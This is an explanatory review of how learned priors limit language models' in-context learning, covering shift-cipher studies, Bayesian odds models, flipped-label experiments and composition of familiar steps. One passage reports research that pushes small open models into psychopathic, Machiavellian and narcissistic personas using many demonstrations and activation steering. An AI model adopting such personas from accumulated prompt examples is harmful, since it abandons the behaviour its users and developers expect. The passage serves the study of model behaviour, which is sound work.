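# How learned priors limit the adaptation of language models to unfamiliar tasks

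## What a learned prior is and how its influence can be seen

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. In chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a user types a prompt and the model produces the words that follow. Training leaves a model with expectations about which words, tasks and answers usually go together. These expectations, which the model has before the prompt gives it any evidence, are its prior. A good prior lets a model identify a task from a few words, but it can also lead the model to solve a familiar problem instead of the one the user set.

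### Where the expectations come from

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a language model receives a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or, often, a fragment of one) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I wrote a", after which a trained model should rate "letter" and "book" as likely and "waffle" as unlikely. Models also learn whole tasks this way, because internet text contains sums, summaries and translations, and a model that can add will better predict what follows "17 + 34 =".

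In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, reason and behave as an assistant. This stage also shapes the prior, though most early research on the subject left it out.

A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, but the prompt can still change what the model does. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a capable model will answer "maison". Researchers call this in-context learning, and call each worked pair a demonstration. A task's framing is the wording, labels, rules, names and format in which the prompt presents it.

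In-context learning would be impossible without a prior. Suppose that a learner must sort ten objects into two classes and has been shown the correct classes of three. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to sort ten objects, and 2^7 = 128 of them agree with the three known cases. For any object the learner has not yet seen, 64 of those 128 ways put it in the first class and 64 in the second. A learner that treated all 1,024 ways as equally likely could therefore predict the class of the fourth object no better than before it saw any examples, and the same would be true of the tenth object after it had seen nine. Examples help only a learner that already treats some patterns as more likely than others. Two English words paired with their French translations fit the rule "translate into French", but they also fit endlessly many rules that nobody would think of. Pretraining makes translation the natural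 guess.

So a prior is not a defect. The trouble starts when it outweighs good evidence for something else.

### The water jars

Psychologists knew of this problem in people long before language models existed. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published an experiment in which people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). One group practised on five problems that all had this solution. They were then given problems such as measuring 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The same formula works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but it is quicker to fill A and pour off enough to fill C (23 − 3 = 20). Most of the practised group missed the quicker method, while nearly everyone in a control group without the practice found it.

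Luchins also set a problem on which the formula fails outright. Jars of 28, 76 and 3 with a target of 25 would be such a problem, because A − C gives 25 while B − A − 2C gives 42. In one test of schoolchildren, 58% failed the problem under ordinary conditions, and under a stressful speed test only three of 98 solved it. A warning helped practised solvers, over half of whom used the simplest solution on the remaining problems after Luchins told them "Don't be blind".

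The effect is called Einstellung, German for "set" or "attitude", and it only partly parallels a language model's prior. Luchins's subjects picked up their habit from five problems in one sitting, which resembles giving a model demonstrations in a prompt, whereas a model's prior reflects its whole training corpus.

### The cipher test

For language models, the idea comes mainly from "Embers of Autoregression", which R. Thomas McCoy and four colleagues released as a preprint in 2023 and published in PNAS in 2024. "Autoregression" is the technical term for next-word prediction. McCoy and his colleagues argue that a model trained to predict internet text will show traces of that training even on tasks where the likelihood of a piece of text should be irrelevant.

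McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". To decode a message, you count back the same number of places. The procedure is the same for every shift and message, and each message has one correct answer. They took 100 sentences from an online news service, made less likely versions by swapping in odd but grammatical words, and made very unlikely versions by shuffling the words of those altered sentences. They encoded all of them with a shift of 13. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

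The size of the shift mattered even more. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for a textbook. The longer preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), reports that GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3, and only 2% at a shift of 2. Counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap, but the frequency of each shift in a large sample of web text explains the pattern well. The pattern did not fully hold for Claude 3, an Anthropic model, which did well on some rare shifts, though its accuracy still peaked at 13.

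These scores are from 2023 and early 2024, and the prompts asked only for the answer. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for such models, not that any task is impossible for them.

GPT-4's errors show the influence of its prior more clearly than its scores do. It almost always failed to decode shift ciphers with a shift of 10, and in one case it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. By Bayes' rule, the less information a model gets from the coded letters, the more its answer depends on which sentences are likely in general, and famous quotations are among the most likely.

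Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small models random strings of letters and measured the probability that each model assigned to every shift from 0 to 25. A random string hides no message, so it gives no evidence for one shift over another. All three models still assigned some shifts a higher probability than others. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured a few small shifts, and the larger version strongly favoured a single value, which the researchers tentatively connect with Caesar's shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread probability more widely and gave more weight to large shifts. The researchers caution that the distribution they recover summarises the model's behaviour and need not exist inside the network. The study is a strong demonstration that models have different priors about the same question,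 but it covers only models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

The likelihood of the sentence being decoded also affects accuracy in o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 released in September 2024. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them decode a cipher letter by letter. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the study with o1-preview and found that its accuracy on shift ciphers was 92% for the most likely sentences and 47% for the least likely. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no narrower.

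The disadvantage of rare tasks shrank much more. On the original test sets, o1-preview did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. The difference returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for instance by asking the model to sort lists in which every word began with "i" into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. Accuracy alone can also hide a prior's influence, since the model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%) but used far more tokens to do so.

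Later cipher studies used other materials. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length by default, on shift ciphers. At a shift of 12, exact-match scores were at most 36% on natural text and 20% on random text, which is consistent with the older results. Neither study provides much evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Rerunning the original sentences on a current reasoning model would show whether the gap has closed.

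### Four kinds of novelty

An unfamiliar task can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a prior does different damage in each.

| What is new | Example | What the prior suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with changed meanings | Demonstrations that mark hostile film reviews "positive" | The ordinary sense of "positive" |
| A familiar look with changed content | A well-known riddle without its trick | The famous answer |
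| Known tasks with changed rules or names | Addition in base 9; a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 | The base-10 sum; numbering from 0 |
| Wholly unfamiliar systems | An unknown language with a grammar and word list in the prompt; a game whose rules the player must discover | Whatever known system looks nearest |

The boundaries between the rows are loose. A shift cipher of 12, for example, is a known task with a changed rule, though an obscure one. The last row differs from the others because an experimenter usually cannot predict which wrong answer the prior will favour. Even so, the borrowed system can sometimes be seen in the model's answers. In *Rashid* (2026), a study of ciphers and language learning, researchers enciphered text in several languages by letter substitution and asked GPT-5.1 to decipher it without naming the language. For Hindi,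 Telugu, Turkish and French, the model consistently took the hidden language to be English. When the script was not Latin, it explained the text as English written in foreign characters.

### Telling interference from inability

A wrong answer on a new task is by itself weak evidence of a learned prior's influence, because the task may simply be too hard. In *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) applied Luchins's idea to language models using puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort sixteen words into four linked groups. The puzzles contain deliberate false trails. One includes Churchill, Marx and Castro, but Castro belongs with Canal Street and other gay districts. GPT-4 did significantly worse than expert human players, and extra demonstrations did not help. Either fixation on the false trails or the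 difficulty of the puzzles would explain this, so Alavi Naeini and colleagues also built two altered versions of the dataset to test the role of the false trails.

Researchers usually isolate the influence of a prior with matched pairs, which are two items that differ in only one feature. If the items are otherwise well matched, any difference in accuracy must come from that feature. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but 32% into reverse alphabetical order. Backwards sorting could be harder for anyone, so McCoy and colleagues added a second pair, sorting numbers in ascending and descending order. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but it mentions ascending and descending order for numbers at roughly similar rates. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so the difficulty of sorting backwards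 does not explain the gap on words.

Researchers also need to check that the model understood the change and has the skills the task requires. For addition in base 9, they can ask which number follows 8. A model that answers "10" has grasped the rule, so its later mistakes need another explanation. McCoy and colleagues had a similar concern about ciphers, since models process tokens and might not know the letters inside them. They asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words, and it got 99.9% right. They also stated the cipher's shift in every prompt and included a worked example.

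Memorisation of the familiar item can also distort the comparison in a matched pair. If a model has stored that item and its answer, a high score on it shows recall, and the drop on the altered item overstates how much the change reduced the model's reasoning ability. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, checked for this by giving models the first 40% of each original riddle and asking for the rest word for word. If a model closely reproduces text that nobody could guess from the beginning, that is good evidence that it has stored the riddle.

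The most direct sign of a prior is an intrusion error, a wrong answer that would have been right for the familiar version of the problem. In base 9, 27 + 14 is 42. An answer of 41 is an intrusion from base 10, whereas 37 is an ordinary mistake. McCoy and colleagues counted such errors by changing one word in each of their likely sentences to a similar but improbable one, then encoding the result for the models to decode. When the encoded sentence said names were "chanted" for security reasons, GPT-4 produced "changed". Both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 restored the likely word more often than they decoded the real one. Random errors would seldom have produced exactly the likely word.

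An intrusion can occur when a model understands the new task but is pulled toward a familiar answer, or when it understands nothing and falls back on one. The cipher errors include both cases. At a shift of 13, GPT-4's outputs differed from the correct sentence by 3.4 letters on average, so it had decoded nearly the whole message and the prior altered only a word or two. At a shift of 10, they differed by 68.4 letters on average, so the model had decoded almost nothing and the prior supplied the entire sentence.

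## How a model weighs its prior against the prompt

A prior matters less as the prompt supplies more evidence. Bayes' rule gives the exact trade-off for an ideal reasoner, and Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models roughly follow it. On their account, a model infers which of its training tasks would produce the demonstrations in the prompt and answers accordingly, rather than learning a new task from them. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

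### The odds formula

Suppose that a prompt contains demonstrations D, and that two tasks could explain them. Task A marks hostile film reviews "positive", while task B uses the word in its ordinary sense. Bayes' rule then gives

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two tasks before the model sees any demonstrations. P(D | A) and P(D | B) are the probabilities that task A and task B, respectively, would produce the demonstrations D. P(A | D) and P(B | D) are the probabilities of the tasks after the model has seen D. The posterior odds of A over B are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the demonstrations.

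Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the demonstrations are independent of one another once the task is fixed, each adds its own amount to the log-odds, while the prior's contribution stays the same. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%.

Suppose task A has a prior probability of 1%. Its odds are 1 to 99, and its log-odds, the natural logarithm of 1/99, are about −4.6. If each demonstration is about 2.7 times as likely under task A as under task B, each one adds 1 to the log-odds. After four demonstrations the log-odds are −0.6, and task A has a probability of about 36%. After five they are 0.4, and its probability is about 60%. If the prior probability were zero, the odds would stay at zero regardless of the likelihood ratio or the number of demonstrations.

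A model that works this way averages the predictions for each task, weighting each by how probable that task is given the prompt, so it need not settle on one task.

### Why training on text might produce this

Predicting the next word rewards a model for recognising what kind of document it is reading. In a short biography, for example, a nationality and then an occupation usually follow the name. Xie and colleagues argue that models use the same skill to interpret demonstrations in a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

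Such a prompt differs from ordinary text, because real biographies seldom jump from a nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still reach the best possible answer as the number of demonstrations grows, if each demonstration adds more information about the task than the unnatural transitions between demonstrations remove. Longer demonstrations help because their inputs also provide evidence about the task. The proof assumes that a hidden Markov model, a simple random process, generated each training document, that the language model has learned the distribution of those documents perfectly, and that the prompt's task was among those in training.

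They then trained small networks on artificial text with five underlying "concepts", each with its own probabilities for what follows what. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. Demonstrations made no difference for a network trained on only one concept, which fits the theory, since there was nothing to infer. They also failed for concepts that had not appeared in training, as expected if those concepts have a prior of zero.

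In some settings, a few demonstrations lowered accuracy, and adding more restored it. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format initially interferes with the network's predictions. The account therefore doesn't imply that adding another demonstration always helps.

### What makes a demonstration informative

The number of demonstrations matters less than how well they distinguish the intended task from other plausible ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) gives an example. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so the likelihood ratio between those rules is 1 and the prior determines what follows "USA". The pairs "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rule out "name the capital".

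They tested this by asking Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to name the sport that their dataset assigned to a country. The model scored 60% with eight demonstrations that used distinctive national sports. With eight demonstrations that fitted several rules, it scored 20%, no better than the 27% it scored with two of that kind. These results agree with the formula, although the distinctive examples may also have helped by showing the model what kind of sport to name.

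Sometimes no wording of the prompt can distinguish the tasks. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. Severity varies continuously, but every severity within the same tenth of the range produces the same report. If the right treatment depends on the exact severity, a model that sees only the report must compromise between patients who need different treatments, however large the model is and however much data its developers have. The paper proves more generally that when a family of tasks contains more information than the prompt can carry to the model, some tasks become indistinguishable and the error cannot fall below a certain minimum.

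They also prove that an error can remain after the model has identified the task perfectly, if safety rules exclude the answer the user needs. Their example is a rule that caps how strongly a medical system may predict an emergency.

Both results show limits on what prompting can achieve, but neither is a test of whether models follow Bayes' rule. They describe failures that an experimenter could mistake for a prior too strong for the prompt to override. If the prompt fits two tasks equally well, the model can reasonably guess the familiar one, and the remedy is to add information to the prompt.

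### When evidence has diminishing returns

The example with five demonstrations assumed that the fifth counts as much as the first. In real language models it seems to count for less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first released in November 2025, model the log-odds of a target behaviour as

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

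N is the number of demonstrations, and b is the log prior odds. γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the evidence from each added demonstration shrinks. If α is 0, the total evidence grows in proportion to N, as in the simple formula. If α is 0.5, it grows as the square root of N.

The last term, a·m, represents steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the network's hidden representations as it runs. Here, m is the strength of the steering and a is the model's sensitivity to it. Because a·m doesn't depend on the prompt, steering works like a change in the prior.

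When returns diminish, a low prior takes many more demonstrations to overcome. The table lists how many are needed to pass 50% when γ is 1 and there is no steering.

| Prior probability | Log-odds | Evidence grows as N | Evidence grows as √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 5 | 22 |
| 0.01% | −9.2 | 10 | 85 |
| 0 | −∞ | no number suffices | no number suffices |

In the 1% row, 21 demonstrations provide 4.58 units of evidence, just short of the required 4.60, and 22 provide 4.69. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would reduce the number of demonstrations needed from 22 to 7.

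The formula also predicts that a model may hardly respond to the first demonstrations, then change its behaviour over the next few, because log-odds that rise steadily produce an S-shaped curve when converted to probabilities.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, small open language models released in 2024. They needed behaviours that a language model could produce but rarely would, so they chose five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each demonstration was a question about whether the language model would say a particular statement, followed by the answer that fitted the persona. Prompts contained up to 128 demonstrations. The researchers then measured the probability that the language model assigned to the persona's answer to a new question.

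They fitted a, b, γ and α to part of the data and predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had held back. For Llama, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The formula also predicted how many demonstrations it would take for the model to switch to the persona, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

The fit was equally good for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but this model adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to express. It was 0.96 on a task that swapped the meanings of sentiment labels, and the model needed many more demonstrations for this task than for the personas.

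These predictions are good, but they support the formula more strongly than the Bayesian explanation of it. The researchers estimated b from the same kind of data they then used the formula to predict, so they had no independent measurement of the prior. Many smooth S-shaped curves would also correlate highly with the results.

The exponent α is also an addition. Earlier studies had found that predictions improve with context length according to a power law, and Bigelow and colleagues built this in, following a derivation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). Bayes' rule does not discount later demonstrations when demonstrations are independent. A discount could mean that models underuse later demonstrations, or that they sensibly treat similar questions as partly repeating one another.

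The formula also has limits. It describes averages over many prompts better than it does individual responses. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

### Instructions that training never paired with the task

Demonstrations often come with an instruction, which is also evidence about the task. A speaker of Indian English may write "please revert with the numbers", meaning "reply", but a model trained on a lot of code has mostly seen "revert" used for undoing a change. Tong and colleagues call an instruction unsupported if training never paired it with the intended task, even if its words are common elsewhere.

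Taken literally, Bayes' rule would let a single odd word rule out the intended task. If that task has no chance of producing the word "revert", the whole prompt has a likelihood of zero under it, and adding demonstrations cannot change that.

Tong and colleagues avoid this by replacing the zero with a finite penalty. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so one can draw a straight line from a familiar instruction to an odd one, passing through points that match no actual words. They assume that the instruction's log-likelihood ratio, which is well defined at the familiar end, extends smoothly along that line to a finite value at the odd end, and they use that value as the penalty.

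A single odd instruction then lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount, however many demonstrations follow. If it lowers them by 6 units in the example with a 1% prior and one unit of evidence per demonstration, the log-odds start at −10.6 instead of −4.6, and the eleventh demonstration takes them past zero. Repeating the instruction beside every demonstration doesn't lower the log-odds further, because the copies add no information.

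If each demonstration comes with a different odd instruction, each instruction can add its own penalty. With a penalty of 0.5 units, every demonstration still makes a net gain of 0.5 and ten are enough, but with a penalty of 1.2 units, every extra demonstration makes things worse. Occasional typos in an otherwise standard template should do little harm, because their total penalty grows more slowly than the evidence.

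Under the theorem for a fixed odd instruction, an idealised predictor's error shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate. The theorem assumes a finite set of tasks, a target task that was present in training, and demonstrations that distinguish that task from all others. For a real model, the bound has an extra term for how far the model departs from the ideal, and more demonstrations may not reduce it. Training data doesn't determine the penalty, because by definition it contains no examples of the pairing. Tong and colleagues take the value from how the network scores instructions, and acknowledge that it may not be semantically correct.

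In their main experiment on instructions, they gave Qwen3-235B between 1 and 50 worked sums, followed by an addition problem whose answer was 1345. In one version, the sums used a plus sign. In another, they used a multiplication sign throughout, though the answers were still sums. In a third, each sum used a multiplication, division or minus sign chosen at random.

The researchers tracked how much the log-probability of each correct digit changed as they added demonstrations. With the constant wrong sign, the changes were large at first and then shrank as the model's confidence recovered. With random signs, confidence stayed low and kept jumping sharply, even after many demonstrations.

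This is the predicted pattern, but the evidence is thin. The experiment used one problem and measured probabilities, not accuracy. Nobody outside Alibaba can check whether the training data ever paired a multiplication sign with addition. Any learner that can pick up regularities would also do better with a consistent wrong sign than with random ones, whether or not it follows Bayes' rule.

A second experiment tested whether networks treat repeated instructions as one piece of evidence. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) on sequences that contained both distinct instructions and copies of them. The networks' answers shifted with the number of distinct instructions, and the number of copies had no detectable additional effect. The networks learned to discount copies from the training sequences, so other language models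 may not do the same.

### Tasks that were not in training

A model can overcome a finite penalty on an odd instruction, but it still can't recognise a task whose own prior is zero. Tong and colleagues propose that if such a task breaks down into familiar steps, the model can carry them out one at a time without recognising the whole task. The final error is then at most the sum of the errors at each step, so one unreliable step can spoil the result.

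One experiment tested the idea by training small transformers on three operations in arithmetic modulo 17, in which numbers wrap round after 16. The operations were add 1, double, and subtract 3. Performed in that order, they turn x into 2x − 1, a rule the networks had not been trained on.

When the networks were asked for the result directly, they were wrong about 96% of the time even after 64 demonstrations, no better than guessing among 17 numbers. When they followed the three-step plan, their error fell from 46% with one demonstration to 0.8% with 64. Another three-step plan also led to 2x − 1, but its first two operations were new to the networks, and their error stayed between 86% and 91%. Both plans required the same amount of written work, so the gain came from the familiar steps.

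An experiment with Llama 3.2 3B supports the same conclusion. To get the model to add seven-digit numbers, researchers trained it further on the steps of one plan that used six-digit addition. The model did better with that plan than when it answered directly. With a plan that required additions it couldn't do reliably, it did worse than with no plan.

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the plan. A model facing an unfamiliar task would have to find its own, and its prior may lead it to the plan for the familiar version of the task.

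Composition works around a prior of zero, but an unseen task may have a prior above zero. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on a problem with a known best answer. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and their weighted sum plus noise, and had to predict the next sum.

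The researchers varied how many different lists of weights appeared in training, and compared the network with two ideal predictors. One, the memoriser, uses only the lists from training and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that here amounts to assuming the weights came from a bell curve and could take any values.

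With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks pulled the networks towards the memoriser. Above that threshold, it brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the memoriser would have scored better on the training objective, and they handled new tasks about as well as possible.

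The networks did better on new tasks than the memoriser, even after Raventós and colleagues blurred the memoriser's lists by the best possible amount. This suggests that the networks' advantage did not come simply from losing the ability to keep so many lists apart.

The threshold also roughly doubled each time the number of weights in the problem doubled, a modest rise given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. It was lower in a smaller network, which is consistent with limited capacity favouring a general rule over a long list.

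The paper's title calls this behaviour "non-Bayesian", yet Bigelow and colleagues cite it, along with Wurgaft and colleagues, as support for the Bayesian account. The disagreement is about which prior to use. Ridge regression is what Bayes' rule gives for a bell-curve prior, so above the threshold the networks look Bayesian, but with a broader prior than the list of tasks they trained on. This result contradicts the claim that a model's prior simply copies its training data.

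It also suggests why the networks that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text failed on new concepts. Their training data had very little diversity, with only five concepts.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to language. Every regression task was a weighted sum, so the networks were tested on new weights but not on a new kind of problem. Raventós and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large sample of web text. Still, their results give a reason to doubt that more data alone makes a model flexible, because below the threshold, more training without more variety made the networks worse at new tasks.

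### What would count against the Bayesian description

If researchers choose the prior after seeing the results, they can make almost any behaviour look Bayesian. A useful test must either fix the prior in advance or check a property that holds for any prior.

One such check compares a model's current prediction with the predictions it makes after generating more data itself. Suppose a model has seen some tosses of a bent coin and gives heads a 70% chance on the next toss. It then generates that toss, adds the result to the prompt and predicts again. If the model is Bayesian, its new predictions must average 70% over many repetitions. This is the martingale property, and it applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply priors for statistics, describes work from the same year that found that large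 language models violate this property and concluded that their in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

Sensitivity to order is a related warning sign. In the odds formula, independent demonstrations count the same in any order. But when Xie and colleagues gave one of their networks the same four demonstrations in all 24 possible orders, they found differences in accuracy of 10% to 40%. Order does matter in ordinary text, so a model that had learned the statistics of documents perfectly might still respond to it. Explaining the result this way, however, means giving up the simple formula, in which each demonstration adds a fixed amount.

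The comparison is clearest when researchers know the exact posterior. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers to identify whether noisy examples modulo 17 came from addition, subtraction or multiplication. When only a quarter of the examples could distinguish the three operations, exact Bayesian inference from 64 examples left an average probability of about one in 100 million on the wrong operations. The trained networks still had an error of 4.8%. They improved with more examples and with more informative ones, as the theory predicts, but the same evidence shifted their predictions much less than Bayes' rule allows.

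For large language models, a fair test would measure the prior separately and use it to predict how much evidence the model needs. Cheng and colleagues' method, which uses random letters to find the cipher shifts a model prefers, could provide that measurement. If the account is right, a model should need longer messages or more demonstrations for shifts with low prior probability, by an amount that researchers could calculate beforehand. If the predicted amounts were wrong on tasks the model can otherwise perform, adjusting the prior afterwards would not make the explanation valid.

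## When examples in the prompt contradict the meanings of words

A direct way to set a prompt against a prior is to change what the answer words mean. Researchers take a task that a language model already does well, such as judging film reviews, and swap the labels in the demonstrations. A short version of this flipped-label test might contain two demonstrations and one new review:

| Review | Label in the prompt |
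|---|---|
| "A warm and very funny film." | negative |
| "Dull from start to finish." | positive |
| "The best acting I've seen this year." | (the model answers) |

The new review is favorable, but the examples label favorable reviews "negative". A model that follows the examples answers "negative", while one that follows the word meanings answers "positive". A model that guesses gives each answer about half the time.

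If researchers grade the answers by the ordinary labels, a model that judges reviews accurately scores near 100% when it keeps to word meanings and near 0% when it follows the examples. A model that is right only 80% of the time with normal labels scores 20% if it flips every answer. Scores near 50% are hard to interpret, because a model that guesses on every review scores about the same as one that follows the examples on half of them.

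Researchers also use random labels, which follow no rule, and arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for praise and "bar" for complaint. Arbitrary labels do follow a rule, but the model has no strong prior about them to overcome.

### Random labels did little harm

Early results suggested that models hardly used the labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to 175 billion (OpenAI's GPT-3). They scored each model both by which label was most probable given the text and by which label made the text most probable. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six of them. Each prompt normally contained 16 demonstrations.

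Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts with no demonstrations.

Other changes to the demonstrations often lowered performance more. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the kind of text, the allowed answers and the format. The model may get the rule connecting texts to labels from its prior.

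They also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong, on nine of the datasets with two of the smaller models. In three of four comparisons, the models kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct demonstrations. In the fourth, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. When a dataset has only two labels, making every label wrong is the same as flipping them, so these small models had already mostly failed a flipped-label test.

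The averages hide some larger effects. Random labels cost GPT-J nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news, for example.

### Some larger models followed flipped labels

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tested flipped labels directly in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). They used OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex families, and Google's PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The flipped-label tests used six two-label datasets, including film reviews, financial news and hate speech. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label, and the researchers flipped the labels on a growing share of them.

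The small models' scores changed little even when every label in the examples was flipped. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. If it had reversed all its answers, it would have scored about 10%, so it followed the examples on most items but not all. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override word meanings emerges as models grow.

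PaLM is the best evidence that only large models can follow flipped labels, since its three versions had the same training data and differed only in size. The OpenAI results are harder to interpret. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, but Wei and colleagues counted it among the "small" models because its accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. Sorting models by behavior makes the claim about size partly true by definition. OpenAI also had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so differences in training could explain some of the pattern.

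The same study compared flipped labels with arbitrary ones. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the large models did almost as well as with ordinary labels, while the small models lost much more accuracy. On some harder datasets, the small models couldn't learn the arbitrary labels. On detecting hate speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the largest Codex model scored above 80% while the smaller ones were near chance.

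On film reviews, a mid-sized model called text-curie-001 followed arbitrary labels better than flipped ones by 74 points. The two conditions were nearly matched, with the same reviews and the same rule to learn but different answer words. Because the model could learn which arbitrary label went with praise, its failure on flipped labels came from the words' ordinary meanings rather than a general inability to learn from demonstrations.

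### Instruction tuning pulled in two directions

Instruction tuning is post-training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. The tuned models were better at learning arbitrary labels. At 8 billion parameters, the gain was 9.6 points, which nearly closed the gap with the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. But the tuned models were worse at following flipped labels. Even when every label was flipped, none of them followed the flipped labels more often than chance.

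A likely reason is that the tuning tasks used ordinary words as answers, so a model that learned to rely more on the meaning of "positive" would have done better on them. Min and colleagues had seen something similar in MetaICL, a model given extra training on using demonstrations from many labelled datasets. It lost less than one point when they randomised the labels in its demonstrations. They suggested that this training encourages a model to use the format of the demonstrations and ignore the connection between texts and labels, which is harder to use.

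Instruction tuning does not always prevent flipping. The model that flipped most clearly, text-davinci-002, belongs to the instruction-tuned InstructGPT family. Wei and colleagues did not compare it with GPT-3, because they couldn't tell whether the two differed only in tuning. The effect of instruction tuning probably depends on which tasks and labels it includes. Researchers have since trained models on arbitrary labels, a method called symbol tuning.

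### How the two results fit together

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-3 was the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, and it was among the models that failed to follow flipped labels in the later study.

Random labels also contradict the ordinary meanings of words less often than flipped labels do. When there are two labels, about half of the random ones agree with the ordinary meanings, so in the Bayesian formula the evidence for and against a flipped rule roughly cancels, and the prior determines the answer. A model could take every label into account and still answer as if it had ignored them, so the random-label test can't show that a model doesn't learn from labels.

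Enough random labels should still make a careful reader suspicious. Suppose a prompt has 16 demonstrations and half of their labels are wrong. If an honest labeller makes a mistake one time in ten, this sequence of labels is about 3,500 times as likely if the labels were chosen by coin toss as if they were chosen honestly. A model that accounts for this should assign lower confidence to its answers.

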